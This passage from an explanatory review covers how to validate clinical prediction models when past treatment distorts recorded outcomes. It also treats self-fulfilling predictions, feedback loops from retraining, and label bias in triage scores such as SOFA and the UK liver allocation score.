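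Keogh and van Geloven also applied the method to models for 43,190 people who joined the American liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. The models predicted death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The models were much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant (weighted AUC 0.781) than by their risk with one (0.552). Meijerink and colleagues point out that an AUC near 0.5 can mean that the patients are alike, and the predicted risks after a transplant covered a narrow range, so the low figure doesn't prove that an assumption failed.

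### Testing a model that is itself wrong

Boyer and colleagues prove that such a test can be valid even when the model is wrong. If consistency, exchangeability and positivity hold in the test data, the model's mean squared error under treatment a is

E[ 1(A = a) / P(A = a | X) × (Y − prediction)² ]

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for patients who received treatment a and 0 for everyone else. Everything in the formula can be estimated from the records, and nothing in it requires the prediction to come from a good model. A hospital could therefore test an old risk calculator whose developers never considered treatment, or even a single blood marker.

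An analyst can also estimate this error by modelling how large it tends to be among patients who received treatment a, then averaging the result over all patients. A doubly robust estimate combines this model with weighting. If the supporting models are right, weighting, modelling the error and the doubly robust estimate should all agree apart from chance.

In Boyer and colleagues' statin study, the three methods of estimating error if nobody had taken statins did not agree closely. An ordinary heart-risk model had an error of 0.069 against recorded outcomes, and the methods estimated its error without statins as 0.086, 0.109 and 0.090. The researchers concluded that at least one of the models used to make these estimates was probably wrong. All three methods still gave the model designed for untreated risk a lower error than the ordinary model, though by as little as 0.001. The paper is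 inconsistent about the AUC without statins, which is higher in its table but lower in its text.

### Does the test only repeat the model's assumptions?

A developer who uses weights to build a model and then similar weights to test it may make the same mistake twice. If doctors in the invented hospital had treated the 80 sickest of the severe patients, 76 of the 200 patients would have died without treatment. The weighted test would still estimate 60 deaths, so a model that predicted 60 would pass.

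The assumptions have to hold only where the model is tested, so a developer could choose a hospital whose doctors follow a written treatment protocol and record everything it requires. Exchangeability would be easier to defend there, although a strict protocol may leave few patients of some kinds untreated.

Randomised trials offer a stronger test because the developer can compare predicted untreated risks with outcomes in the untreated arm without using weights. But Keogh and van Geloven note that trials may be small and short and may exclude many kinds of patients. Boyer and colleagues add that trial participants may follow their treatment more closely, or less closely, than other patients do.

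*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) includes a test of whether a model's average treatment effect differs from a trial's by more than chance would explain. On its own, this test may not rule out a model whose predicted risks are badly wrong. If a drug lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10%, a model that predicts a fall from 40% to 30% gets the 10-percentage-point reduction right but predicts twice the actual risk without treatment.

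Researchers can also use trials to check hospital records for confounding, meaning factors that influenced both treatment and outcome. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) warns that a lower limit estimated this way is only the smallest amount of hidden confounding that could explain the data, so the true amount may be larger.

A developer could also test an untreated-risk model on records from before the treatment existed, the same kind of records used in the proton comparison. The test would then assume that nothing else important had changed since, but it would not depend on why doctors treated some patients and not others.

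When no such data exist, a sensitivity analysis can show how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a version for treatment effects that needs only a published estimate and its confidence interval, so any reader can do it.

The same idea applies to calibration. In the invented hospital, let d again be the gap in untreated risk between the treated and untreated severe patients. The ratio of true to predicted deaths is then (60 + 80 × d)/60. If the hospital can accept up to 10% more deaths than predicted, the model passes if d is at most 7.5 percentage points.

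### Decision curves assume untreated risk

To judge whether a model improves decisions, researchers often use decision curve analysis. It compares treating the patients whom a model selects with treating everyone or no one. The researcher picks a threshold t, the risk above which treatment seems worthwhile, and calculates

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients above the threshold who have the event (true positives), and FP is the number above it who do not (false positives). At a threshold of 40%, each unnecessary treatment cancels two thirds of the benefit of a needed one. Repeating the calculation at many thresholds gives the curve.

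A prediction used to decide on treatment has to be about whether the patient would have the event if untreated. In *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the benefit of a true positive as the gain from treating someone who would otherwise have the event. They warn that treatment during follow-up makes predicted risks hard to interpret, because the risks then reflect a mix of treated and untreated outcomes.

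Recorded outcomes cause a similar problem in the decision curve. At a 40% threshold, the correct model for the invented hospital selects all 100 severe patients. Without treatment, 50 of them would die, so the net benefit is 50/200 − 50/200 × 2/3, or 0.083. Only 30 deaths appear in the records, which gives 30/200 − 70/200 × 2/3, or −0.083. On the recorded figures, using the model looks worse than treating nobody, because treatment saved 20 of these patients.

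*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that a model beats treating no one if the event rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone if the rate among the remaining patients is below it. An effective treatment lowers both recorded rates, which biases both comparisons against treatment.

Wang and colleagues use the example of SCORE2, a European heart-risk calculator whose developers did not account for preventive treatment that people started during follow-up. At a 3% threshold, chosen for illustration, its net benefit was 0.0456, compared with 0.0447 for treating everyone. The difference equals about nine extra true positives per 10,000 people. This small advantage might disappear if the recorded outcomes included people whose treatment had prevented an event.

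The paper is mainly about a different problem, which is that a true positive can be worth more in one group than in another. Under its assumptions, that value equals the share of events that treatment prevents, out of those that would happen without it. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, Wang and colleagues take this to be 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87. Judged by net benefit, the better choice was to treat all the men but use SCORE2 to decide which women to treat. For both sexes together, the better choice was to use SCORE2, but Wang and colleagues calculate that this would be wrong overall if the ratio were above 2.16.

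### Reporting accuracy with a margin of uncertainty

Tal objects to presenting an AUC or a similar score as the final measure of a model's accuracy when the score shows only how well the model reproduces labels. He proposes that developers report accuracy relative to the target as the decision maker defines it, with a margin for the unknown error, as metrologists do for clocks. He acknowledges that machine learning methods for doing this are still at an early stage.

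He does not set out what a report would contain, but the methods above supply most of it. For the invented hospital, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Risk of death if nobody receives treatment |
| Patients with a recorded value | 80 of 100 mild, 20 of 100 severe |
| Average predicted risk | 30% |
| Risk estimated by weighting | 30% |
| 95% range from chance alone | 19% to 41% |
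| Estimate if the treated severe patients' untreated risk was up to 20 points higher | 30% to 38% |
| Range with no assumption about treated patients | 9% to 59% |

The report should give these margins separately. Adding patients would narrow the margin due to chance, but not the 20-point margin, which is a judgement about how doctors chose whom to treat. A single combined figure would look like a measured error, although nobody can run the experiments needed to measure it. The report should also list any kinds of patient who always received treatment, since nobody can test the model's predictions for them.

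Scoring a model against recorded labels can overestimate or underestimate its accuracy, so developers can't correct the score by simply marking it down. Tal writes that such scoring overestimates accuracy, and it does for the invented hospital's current-care model, whose Brier score is better against the records than it would be if nobody received treatment. But the correct model's AUC is lower against the records (0.67) than for the target (0.74). In another of Boyer and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary AUC was also lower than the true one, at 0.742 compared with 0.784.

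For a diagnosis model, the report would give the share of patients in each group whom doctors tested, and the range of disease rates that are possible given that the other patients were not tested.

Even researchers who set out to predict outcomes under a chosen treatment have rarely made such checks. Keogh and van Geloven cite a 2021 review that found 13 studies of this kind, none of which assessed how well its predictions performed.

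Reviewers can appraise published models with a checklist called PROBAST+AI. It has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied it. The questions fall under four headings: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Six further items cover whether the model suits the intended use.

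Later treatment and selective testing have no headings of their own, so reviewers need to consider them under the existing ones. The models in that review predict type 2 diabetes in women who had diabetes during pregnancy. A woman who never returns for a blood test is unlikely to have a recorded diagnosis, so a reviewer would want to know how many women were tested. Keogh and van Geloven stress that the data used to test a model must show when patients started and stopped treatment, and must include any factors needed to control for confounding, even those the model does not use.

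## How predictions change the outcomes they predict

Tests on past records measure how well a model predicts outcomes before anyone acts on its predictions. Once doctors use the predictions, some patients get different care, and their outcomes change. For example, a prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to treat that patient more intensively or to stop treatment. Philosophers and computer scientists call predictions that affect outcomes in this way performative.

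A prediction that changes a decision is self-defeating if the change makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if it makes the outcome more likely. Either can be good or bad. As Zezulka and Genin point out, we usually want predictions of high risk to be self-defeating and predictions of low risk to come true.

### Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

A hospital would probably notice an error like the one about asthma. If the invented hospital moved all its asthma patients to ordinary care because of their predicted 7.4% risk of death, 20% of them would die. Many patients would die needlessly, but the records would show a death rate well above the prediction.

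When doctors withhold treatment because a patient seems unlikely to survive, the records do not show whether treatment would have changed the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who is offered ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the example, doctors offer ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors do not offer ECMO and the patient dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction, even if ECMO would have saved the patient.

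Balcarcel and colleagues note that ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, but a stem-cell transplant patient with the same predicted risk might benefit greatly from it.

Successful treatment can also make a good model look inaccurate. In another of their examples, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital might stop using it.

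### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can do harm and still score well. They consider a hospital that treats patients whose predicted probability of an outcome is above a threshold. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. They define two properties:

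- A model is harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one.
- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after the hospital starts using it is at least as high as before.

This technical definition of "self-fulfilling" covers models that help patients, and even models that change nothing, as long as the AUC does not fall.

The main example is a cancer centre that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage disease. Because of the side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

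The following invented figures show the effect on the AUC. There are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Alive at six months, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

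Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that whether a rise in AUC is a good sign, as it is in other settings, depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
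| Everyone | Patients at high predicted risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high predicted risk | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so the AUC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer. The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The pneumonia project resembles the third row, since its patients had all been in hospital and the model would have kept only the high-risk ones there. If asthma patients died at home, the AUC would fall. The bottom row describes an ordinary preventive drug. If it works, high-risk patients have fewer heart attacks and the AUC falls, which could lead a hospital to abandon a useful model.

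If a treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to those with a good prognosis, the model is always self-fulfilling in this sense, however high or low its AUC was on past data. The researchers also calculated the change in AUC for a range of realistic settings and found that some harmful models gained more than 0.1, even when the treatment was not unusually strong and worked about as well in one group as in the other.

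### Calibration before and after use

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have revealed a problem. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

They also prove that a model can stay calibrated only if its use leaves the outcomes it predicts unchanged. Let π₀(x) be 1 if patients with feature x received treatment before the hospital used the model and 0 if they did not, and let π₁(x) be the same for the period afterwards. The event rate in that group changes by

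(π₁(x) − π₀(x)) × (P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x))

A model that is calibrated in both periods predicts the event rate correctly in both, so the rate cannot have changed. One of the two factors must therefore be zero, so either doctors treat the group as they did before or the treatment makes no difference to the group's outcome.

Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, because a treatment has drawbacks besides its effect on the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude otherwise. If the cancer centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the centre's aim.

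A loss of calibration does not show whether a model is doing harm. If nothing else has changed, outcomes worse than predicted suggest harm and better outcomes suggest benefit. But in a real hospital, other things have usually changed too, including the staff, drugs and mix of patients.

These results assume a single feature with two values, one treatment that patients either get or don't, and an unchanged mix of patients. They also assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and now follows the threshold exactly. Hospitals have usually treated only some patients, so the table can't be applied to them directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it to check for harm from a model already in use when a hospital has skipped a proper evaluation, and do not recommend it for new models.

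With more features, even the calibration result can fail. Suppose a hospital stops treating everyone with a predicted risk of 20%. If the treatment had been helping half of these patients and harming the other half by the same amount, stopping it would change each patient's risk but leave the group's event rate at 20%.

*2-Step Agent* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. It allows many features and treatments with more than two options, such as different doses. It also replaces the fixed threshold with a decision maker who uses a model's prediction to update beliefs about patients in general, then chooses a treatment for the new patient. The model is "treatment-naive", meaning that it does not take treatment as an input, so the decision maker must make assumptions about how past patients were treated.

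### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

The best evidence of self-fulfilling predictions in practice concerns doctors' own judgements rather than models. Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If tests suggest severe brain damage, doctors and family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

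*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, the prediction may change only the manner of death, because the patient would have died anyway. It may also lead to the preventable death of a patient who would have woken up, and the records look the same in both cases.

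Such decisions are common. Among the German hospital patients described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, almost all deaths from brain injury came after doctors withdrew care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was uncertain.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 patients at one American centre to estimate how many might have recovered. For 1,431 of them, most of whom had died after doctors withdrew life support, the outcome under full treatment was unknown. Specialists estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery if life support had continued. Shen and colleagues appear to have used estimates from the same project to train their network.

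In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, but all the experts did so in only 227 cases (16%). At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 203 cases (14%). The typical estimate was below 1%, so these figures do not mean that 64% of these patients would probably have lived.

The experts could recognise patients who did recover. When the researchers mixed in 30 such cases without revealing the outcome, the typical estimate was above 50%. But nobody could check the estimates for patients who had died, and the experts knew these patients had died. If all the unknown outcomes were counted as recoveries, the share of good outcomes would rise from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful.

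Another approach is to study patients whose life support continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 68 had died or were severely disabled. The study examined four signs of brain damage: absent eye reflexes, severely abnormal brain waves, no brain response to nerve stimulation, and a high blood level of a protein released by damaged nerve cells.

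| Signs of severe damage | Patients | Good outcome after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One, within 7 days | 18 | 5 |
| Two or more, within 7 days | 15 | 1 |
| One, within 14 days | 16 | 1 |
| Two or more, within 14 days | 16 | 0 |

These results suggest that predictions based on several tests, repeated over two weeks, are largely right about the injury itself. Goetze and colleagues report that studies in South Korea and Italy, where life support was rarely or never withdrawn, also found no false alarms when two recommended tests agreed. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes patients who stayed on life support despite poor test results, none of whom later recovered unexpectedly.

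However, with no good outcomes among only 16 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Nearly half of the patients excluded because of early withdrawal of care had no brain response to nerve stimulation. Only three patients whose care continued had that result in the second week. All three did badly, but they are the study's only direct evidence of what the result means at that stage. Doctors also knew the test results and may have treated some patients less intensively without formally withdrawing care.

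The danger of a self-fulfilling error is probably greatest when doctors decide early and with limited evidence. When doctors in the American study withdrew life support because they expected brain damage, they did so within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest in half of the cases. The German results were least reliable in the first week, especially when only one test had a bad result.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

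Developers often retrain a model when its accuracy drops. If the model has influenced treatment, the new records include the consequences of its predictions. In the ECMO example, Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model built on records from 2015 to 2020 and used for the next five years, during which stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure no longer get ECMO and all die. Retraining then lowers their predicted survival from 9% to 0%.

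Doctors now have even less reason to offer ECMO. The records also contain no recent patients of this kind who received it, so positivity fails and nobody can estimate its effect from them. If the technology improves so that these patients could benefit, the records will not show it.

Retraining can also undo a model's success. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a complication, treatment halves that risk, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%.

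| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40% |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 20% |

Each version of the model fits the records it was trained on but wrongly predicts what happens after it is deployed. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analysed this kind of "naive updating" and showed that a model's actual performance can get worse even as the methods for fitting it improve.

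A study cited in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) found that retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. Including older records reduces the model's influence on the training data but does not remove it. In the example above, training on equal numbers of patients from the first two periods would give a predicted risk of 30%, which is wrong for both treated and untreated patients.

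*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. These patients' outcomes show what treatment can do, but doctors may have treated them because they looked stronger than the model suggested.

Adding the earlier prediction as a feature does not solve the problem either. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tested models that estimate how likely an outcome is given the prediction made. Such a model can be used to choose the prediction most likely to come true, but the paper warns that maximising accuracy in this way may lead the model to prescribe too much or too little care.

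### Which predictions should doctors see?

Some researchers would deliberately choose predictions that come true once people have reacted to them. Suppose the invented hospital's doctors send more asthma patients to intensive care as the predicted risk of death rises, from half of them at 10% to all of them at 20%. A prediction of 11.8% would then come true. Doctors would send 59% of these patients to intensive care, where 6% die, and the rest to ordinary care, where 20% die. Overall, 11.8% would die.

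This approach allows for how doctors will respond to the prediction, and anyone can check the prediction against recorded outcomes. It would suit a manager who needs to know how many deaths or admissions to expect. But if every asthma patient went to intensive care, only 6% would die, which is 58 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than with the accurate prediction. Zezulka and Genin object that aiming for accuracy in this sense ignores what the prediction is for and gives no way of recognising a harmful self-fulfilling prediction.

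Others would choose predictions for their effects. Juan Perdomo, a computer scientist quoted by Zezulka and Genin, argues that predictions may also "actively steer" outcomes towards socially desirable targets. The case for this is strong when everyone agrees on the goal. If reporting a higher risk saves 58 lives, it seems callous to insist on a figure that will match the records.

Steering works only while doctors trust the predictions. In the example, a prediction of 20% sends everyone to intensive care and is also the patients' true risk under ordinary care, so the developer could label it as such. But if doctors sent only half of the patients to intensive care at 20%, a developer who wanted to steer them might have to report 40%, which is not the patients' risk under any kind of care. Doctors would eventually notice that far fewer patients died than predicted and discount the model's warnings.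 Zezulka and Genin add that steering treats doctors as people to be managed, when the model's purpose was to inform them.

A third approach is more open about its aim. Instead of reporting a risk, the model recommends whom to treat. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the rule as treating a patient when

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

where Y is a benefit, such as survival, and t is the smallest gain that justifies treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the gain is 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones, so any threshold between the two selects the right patients. A rule based on predicted survival selected the wrong ones.

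Learning a decision rule directly can also make better use of limited data, because only errors that change a decision matter. Some methods therefore train a model to make good decisions rather than accurate predictions. Zezulka and Genin accept that this works for people who share the goal built into the rule.

One objection to training a model only to recommend the right treatment is that people with different priorities can't use its recommendations. A recommendation to give radiotherapy already includes a judgement about how much survival is worth the side effects. A patient who would rather spend her last months free of side effects needs to know, for example, that her chance of surviving six months is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. The model's estimates of those two chances may be unreliable.

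Zezulka and Genin propose predicting the outcome under each choice, which should help people evaluate the options by their own values and by those of people they disagree with. In the earlier example of a patient with a severe infection and another with heart failure, one doctor might prioritize the patient at greater risk without treatment, and another the patient who would benefit more from it. From the two sets of risks, both doctors can see that they should choose the patient with the infection.

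Zezulka and Genin also give an example from real data, though it comes from unemployment services. Some policymakers want to give training places to the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment, while others think this wastes money. Using Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin estimated each person's outcome with and without training. Giving places to those at highest risk narrowed the gap between men and women without raising overall long-term unemployment, because training helped high-risk people more. They acknowledge that treatment does not always work best for those at highest risk.

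Their proposal assumes that reporting the two predictions does not change the outcomes under each option. They think this is usually realistic, partly because the people who make the decision often don't provide the service themselves. But in hospitals, the same team often does both. A doctor who reads that a patient should do well on the ward may check on the patient less often, making the prediction wrong.

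Predicting outcomes under each treatment option and learning treatment rules from records both require knowing why past patients received treatment. A hospital could combine the two approaches by showing a recommendation alongside the predicted risks behind it, provided that the developers had tested the accuracy of those predictions. Zezulka and Genin point to work by Kim and Perdomo on models that can find the best rule for each of several goals and estimate the consequences of every rule under consideration. Developers can build such models efficiently from randomised trial data.

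### Trials of a model's use

A model's accuracy does not show whether patients do better when doctors have its predictions, because that also depends on what the doctors would have done without them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing this with a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as doctors, wards or hospitals, to use the model or work without it, then compare the patients' average outcomes. The pneumonia team proposed a similar trial in 1997.

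If individual patients are randomised, a doctor who sees predictions for some of them may start to treat the others differently too, which would make the effect of the predictions harder to measure. Randomising groups avoids this problem.

In the radiotherapy example, 100 of every 200 patients would survive for six months at centres without the model, compared with 80 of every 200 at centres with it. The trial would show this harm even though the model's AUC was higher where doctors used it, and nobody would need to know what would have happened to any particular patient. A trial could likewise show whether access to a prognostic model led to fewer recoveries after cardiac arrest, although nobody could identify the patients who would otherwise have woken.

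Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is easier but less reliable, because other policies may change at the same time and outcomes may already be improving or getting worse.

Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are expensive and can take years, so the model may be out of date by the time they finish. They also note that a result from one hospital may not hold in another with different patients or practices. A trial's average result can also hide harm to a small group of patients. If a trial finds no benefit, the model may be poor or doctors may have ignored it, so researchers need to record how often doctors followed its advice.

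A trial of one version of a model also provides little evidence about a retrained version that leads to different decisions. Regulators have begun to plan for models that change after approval. But van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focused on monitoring predictive performance, which improved by the usual measure in the radiotherapy example even though more patients died.

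## How the gap produces unjust decisions

A label that depends on past care is most misleading for groups whose care differed from others'. Poor outcomes in a group that received worse care can look like a poor prognosis, while a group that rightly received more care can seem to have low need because its outcomes were good. The recorded outcomes are accurate in both cases, but a model that learns to predict them correctly can still lead doctors to withhold care from people who would benefit from it.

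### Worse care that looks like a poor prognosis

Doctors in intensive care sometimes stop treatment because they judge it futile, meaning that it has no realistic chance of saving the patient. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that a model used for this judgement should predict mortality under ideal care. They describe how a model trained on recorded mortality could lead to injustice, roughly in these steps:

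1. Some hospitals provide poorer care or stop treatment sooner, so more of their patients die.
2. Certain kinds of patients, often from underserved communities, mostly go to those hospitals.
3. A developer pools records from many hospitals, and the model learns to associate those patients' features with death. It can do so without knowing their race or hospital, because other features are correlated with both.
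4. Doctors see a high predicted risk for such a patient and withdraw treatment sooner.
5. The patient dies, and the death enters the records as another self-fulfilling prediction.

In the invented example below, two groups are equally ill, but group B has received worse care.

| | Risk of death under good care, either group | Recorded death rate, group A | Recorded death rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
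| Very ill | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| Gravely ill | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Suppose doctors consider withdrawing treatment when the predicted risk of death reaches 95%. They would continue treating very ill patients in group A but not those in group B, even though 25 of every 100 in each group would survive with good care.

Paulus and Kent give this as a warning, without data from a real futility model. They call the problem label bias because the outcome means something different in each group. They note that developers cannot easily detect this bias from the data alone, so someone has to know how the hospitals differ.

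Ideal care is not always the right standard for a bedside decision. If a hospital cannot provide it, a very ill patient who stays there still has a 95% risk of death. The 75% risk under ideal care is a reason to transfer the patient or improve the ward. If neither is possible, continuing treatment because of the lower figure could prolong suffering for little gain.

Tal's skin cancer example also shows how worse care distorts the data. If the training data include few early cancers from Black patients because these patients tend to be diagnosed late, the model may miss an early cancer in another Black patient. The doctor then has less reason to order a biopsy, so that patient is also diagnosed late.

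Late diagnosis can also distort predictions of survival. Suppose 95% of cancer patients survive five years after an early diagnosis and 60% after a late one, whatever their race. If doctors diagnose 80% of white patients early but only 50% of Black patients, the survival rate will be 88% for white patients and 77.5% for Black patients. A model that leaves out the cancer's stage would give Black patients a worse prognosis, although the difference comes entirely from the timing of diagnosis.

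The study Tal cites on late diagnosis concerns mycosis fungoides, a rare lymphoma that appears in the skin, so it is limited evidence about skin cancer in general. Tal also gives no figures for the effect on any model. For diagnosis, at least, researchers could correct much of the problem by examining and biopsying suspicious lesions equally early in both groups.

### Extra care that looks like low need

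Pneumonia patients who also have asthma are a high-risk group, but early, intensive treatment may have lowered their recorded death rate. If so, a model trained on those records would underestimate their risk without that treatment, and a hospital that reserves beds for patients with a high predicted risk would send them home without the care that had protected earlier patients.

In this sequence, the unfair treatment begins only when the hospital acts on the prediction. Tal points out that earlier medical decisions distort the comparison between groups whether or not those decisions were just. The remedy, however, depends on whether they were. A hospital that gave a group worse care should improve both that care and the model, while one that gave high-risk patients extra care should continue to provide it.

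It is often unclear why a group has a low recorded risk. Coots and colleagues discuss an American Heart Association heart failure score that informs decisions about admission to intensive and specialist care. Black patients in the score's training data were less likely to die in hospital, so the score rates them as lower risk. Critics worry that this directs care away from them.

One possible explanation is that patients who had already seen a cardiologist at the hospital were more likely to be admitted to the cardiology service, and fewer Black patients had seen one. The Black patients who were admitted there may have had better access to care than most, and therefore a lower risk. Coots and colleagues caution against using the score where patients differ from those in the training data, such as in hospitals that mainly serve people with poor access to care. But they also think the other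 patients may really have been at higher risk and needed the extra care more.

Whether an error harms a group also depends on how a hospital uses the predictions.

| | High predicted risk leads to more care | High predicted risk leads to less care |
|---|---|---|
| Past care was worse, so predicted risk is too high | The group may get more care than it would under an accurate model | The group loses care that could save lives |
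| Past care was better, so predicted risk is too low | The group loses the care that protected it | The group may get priority over patients with a better chance |

A mortality model that overstates a group's risk could favour the group when a hospital uses it to offer extra monitoring, but harm the group when the hospital uses it to judge whether treatment is futile. Models trained on diagnoses usually make the opposite error, because undertesting makes a group's recorded risk too low.

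### Severity scores in pandemic triage

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American states and hospitals prepared rules, known as crisis standards of care, for rationing intensive care. Many relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives 0 to 4 points for problems in each of six organ systems. Patients with low scores got priority because they seemed most likely to survive.

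*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested how such rules would have ranked 95,549 Black and white patients who were in intensive care at 118 American hospitals in 2014 or 2015. Black and white patients had the same median score, and under a system developed in Pennsylvania, 66.9% of Black patients and 68.0% of white patients qualified for the top tier. But within that tier, 2.7% of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8% of white patients' stays, so similar scores corresponded to a lower risk of death for Black patients.

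The researchers then raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, so that those eligible for a bed had the same odds of death as eligible white patients in the same hospital. By the new cut-off, the Pennsylvania system would have wrongly given Black patients lower priority in 2,601 of 16,688 stays (15.6%) in a severe shortage, with beds only for the top tier. In the mildest shortage, it would have done so in 379 stays, more than half of the 669 in which it would have denied a Black patient a bed.

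Part of the reason may be creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher average creatinine levels than white patients with equally good kidneys, so the score can overstate how ill they are. The Black patients in the study were also about eight years younger on average. The difference in mortality remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and they could not establish its cause.

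These results do not show that unequal care caused the error. The creatinine explanation is an example of what Paulus and Kent call feature bias, in which the same input means different things in different groups. Recorded deaths helped to expose this problem because every patient had received intensive care, the treatment that triage allocates. But if Black patients received worse care than white patients in the same hospital, their risk under equal care would be even lower than the records suggest, and a two-point correction would be too small.

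Studies from the pandemic also found that Black patients tended to score worse. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covered 498 adults in intensive care and found that Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that Black patients had higher odds of a score of 6 or more.

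Higher scores for Black patients would not be an error if they were also more likely to die. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports that Black patients with Covid-19 had higher scores but no significant difference in hospital mortality.

### Who gets a donated liver?

The UK's liver allocation score, the Transplant Benefit Score, compares what would happen to a patient with and without treatment, as Zezulka and Genin recommend. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, it uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The allocation scheme, which began in 2018, was meant to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

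NHS Blood and Transplant calculates the score as

score = predicted five-year survival after the transplant − predicted survival on the waiting list

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* why the five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. The figures below are invented.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
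|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Gain over five years | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 25 | 12 |

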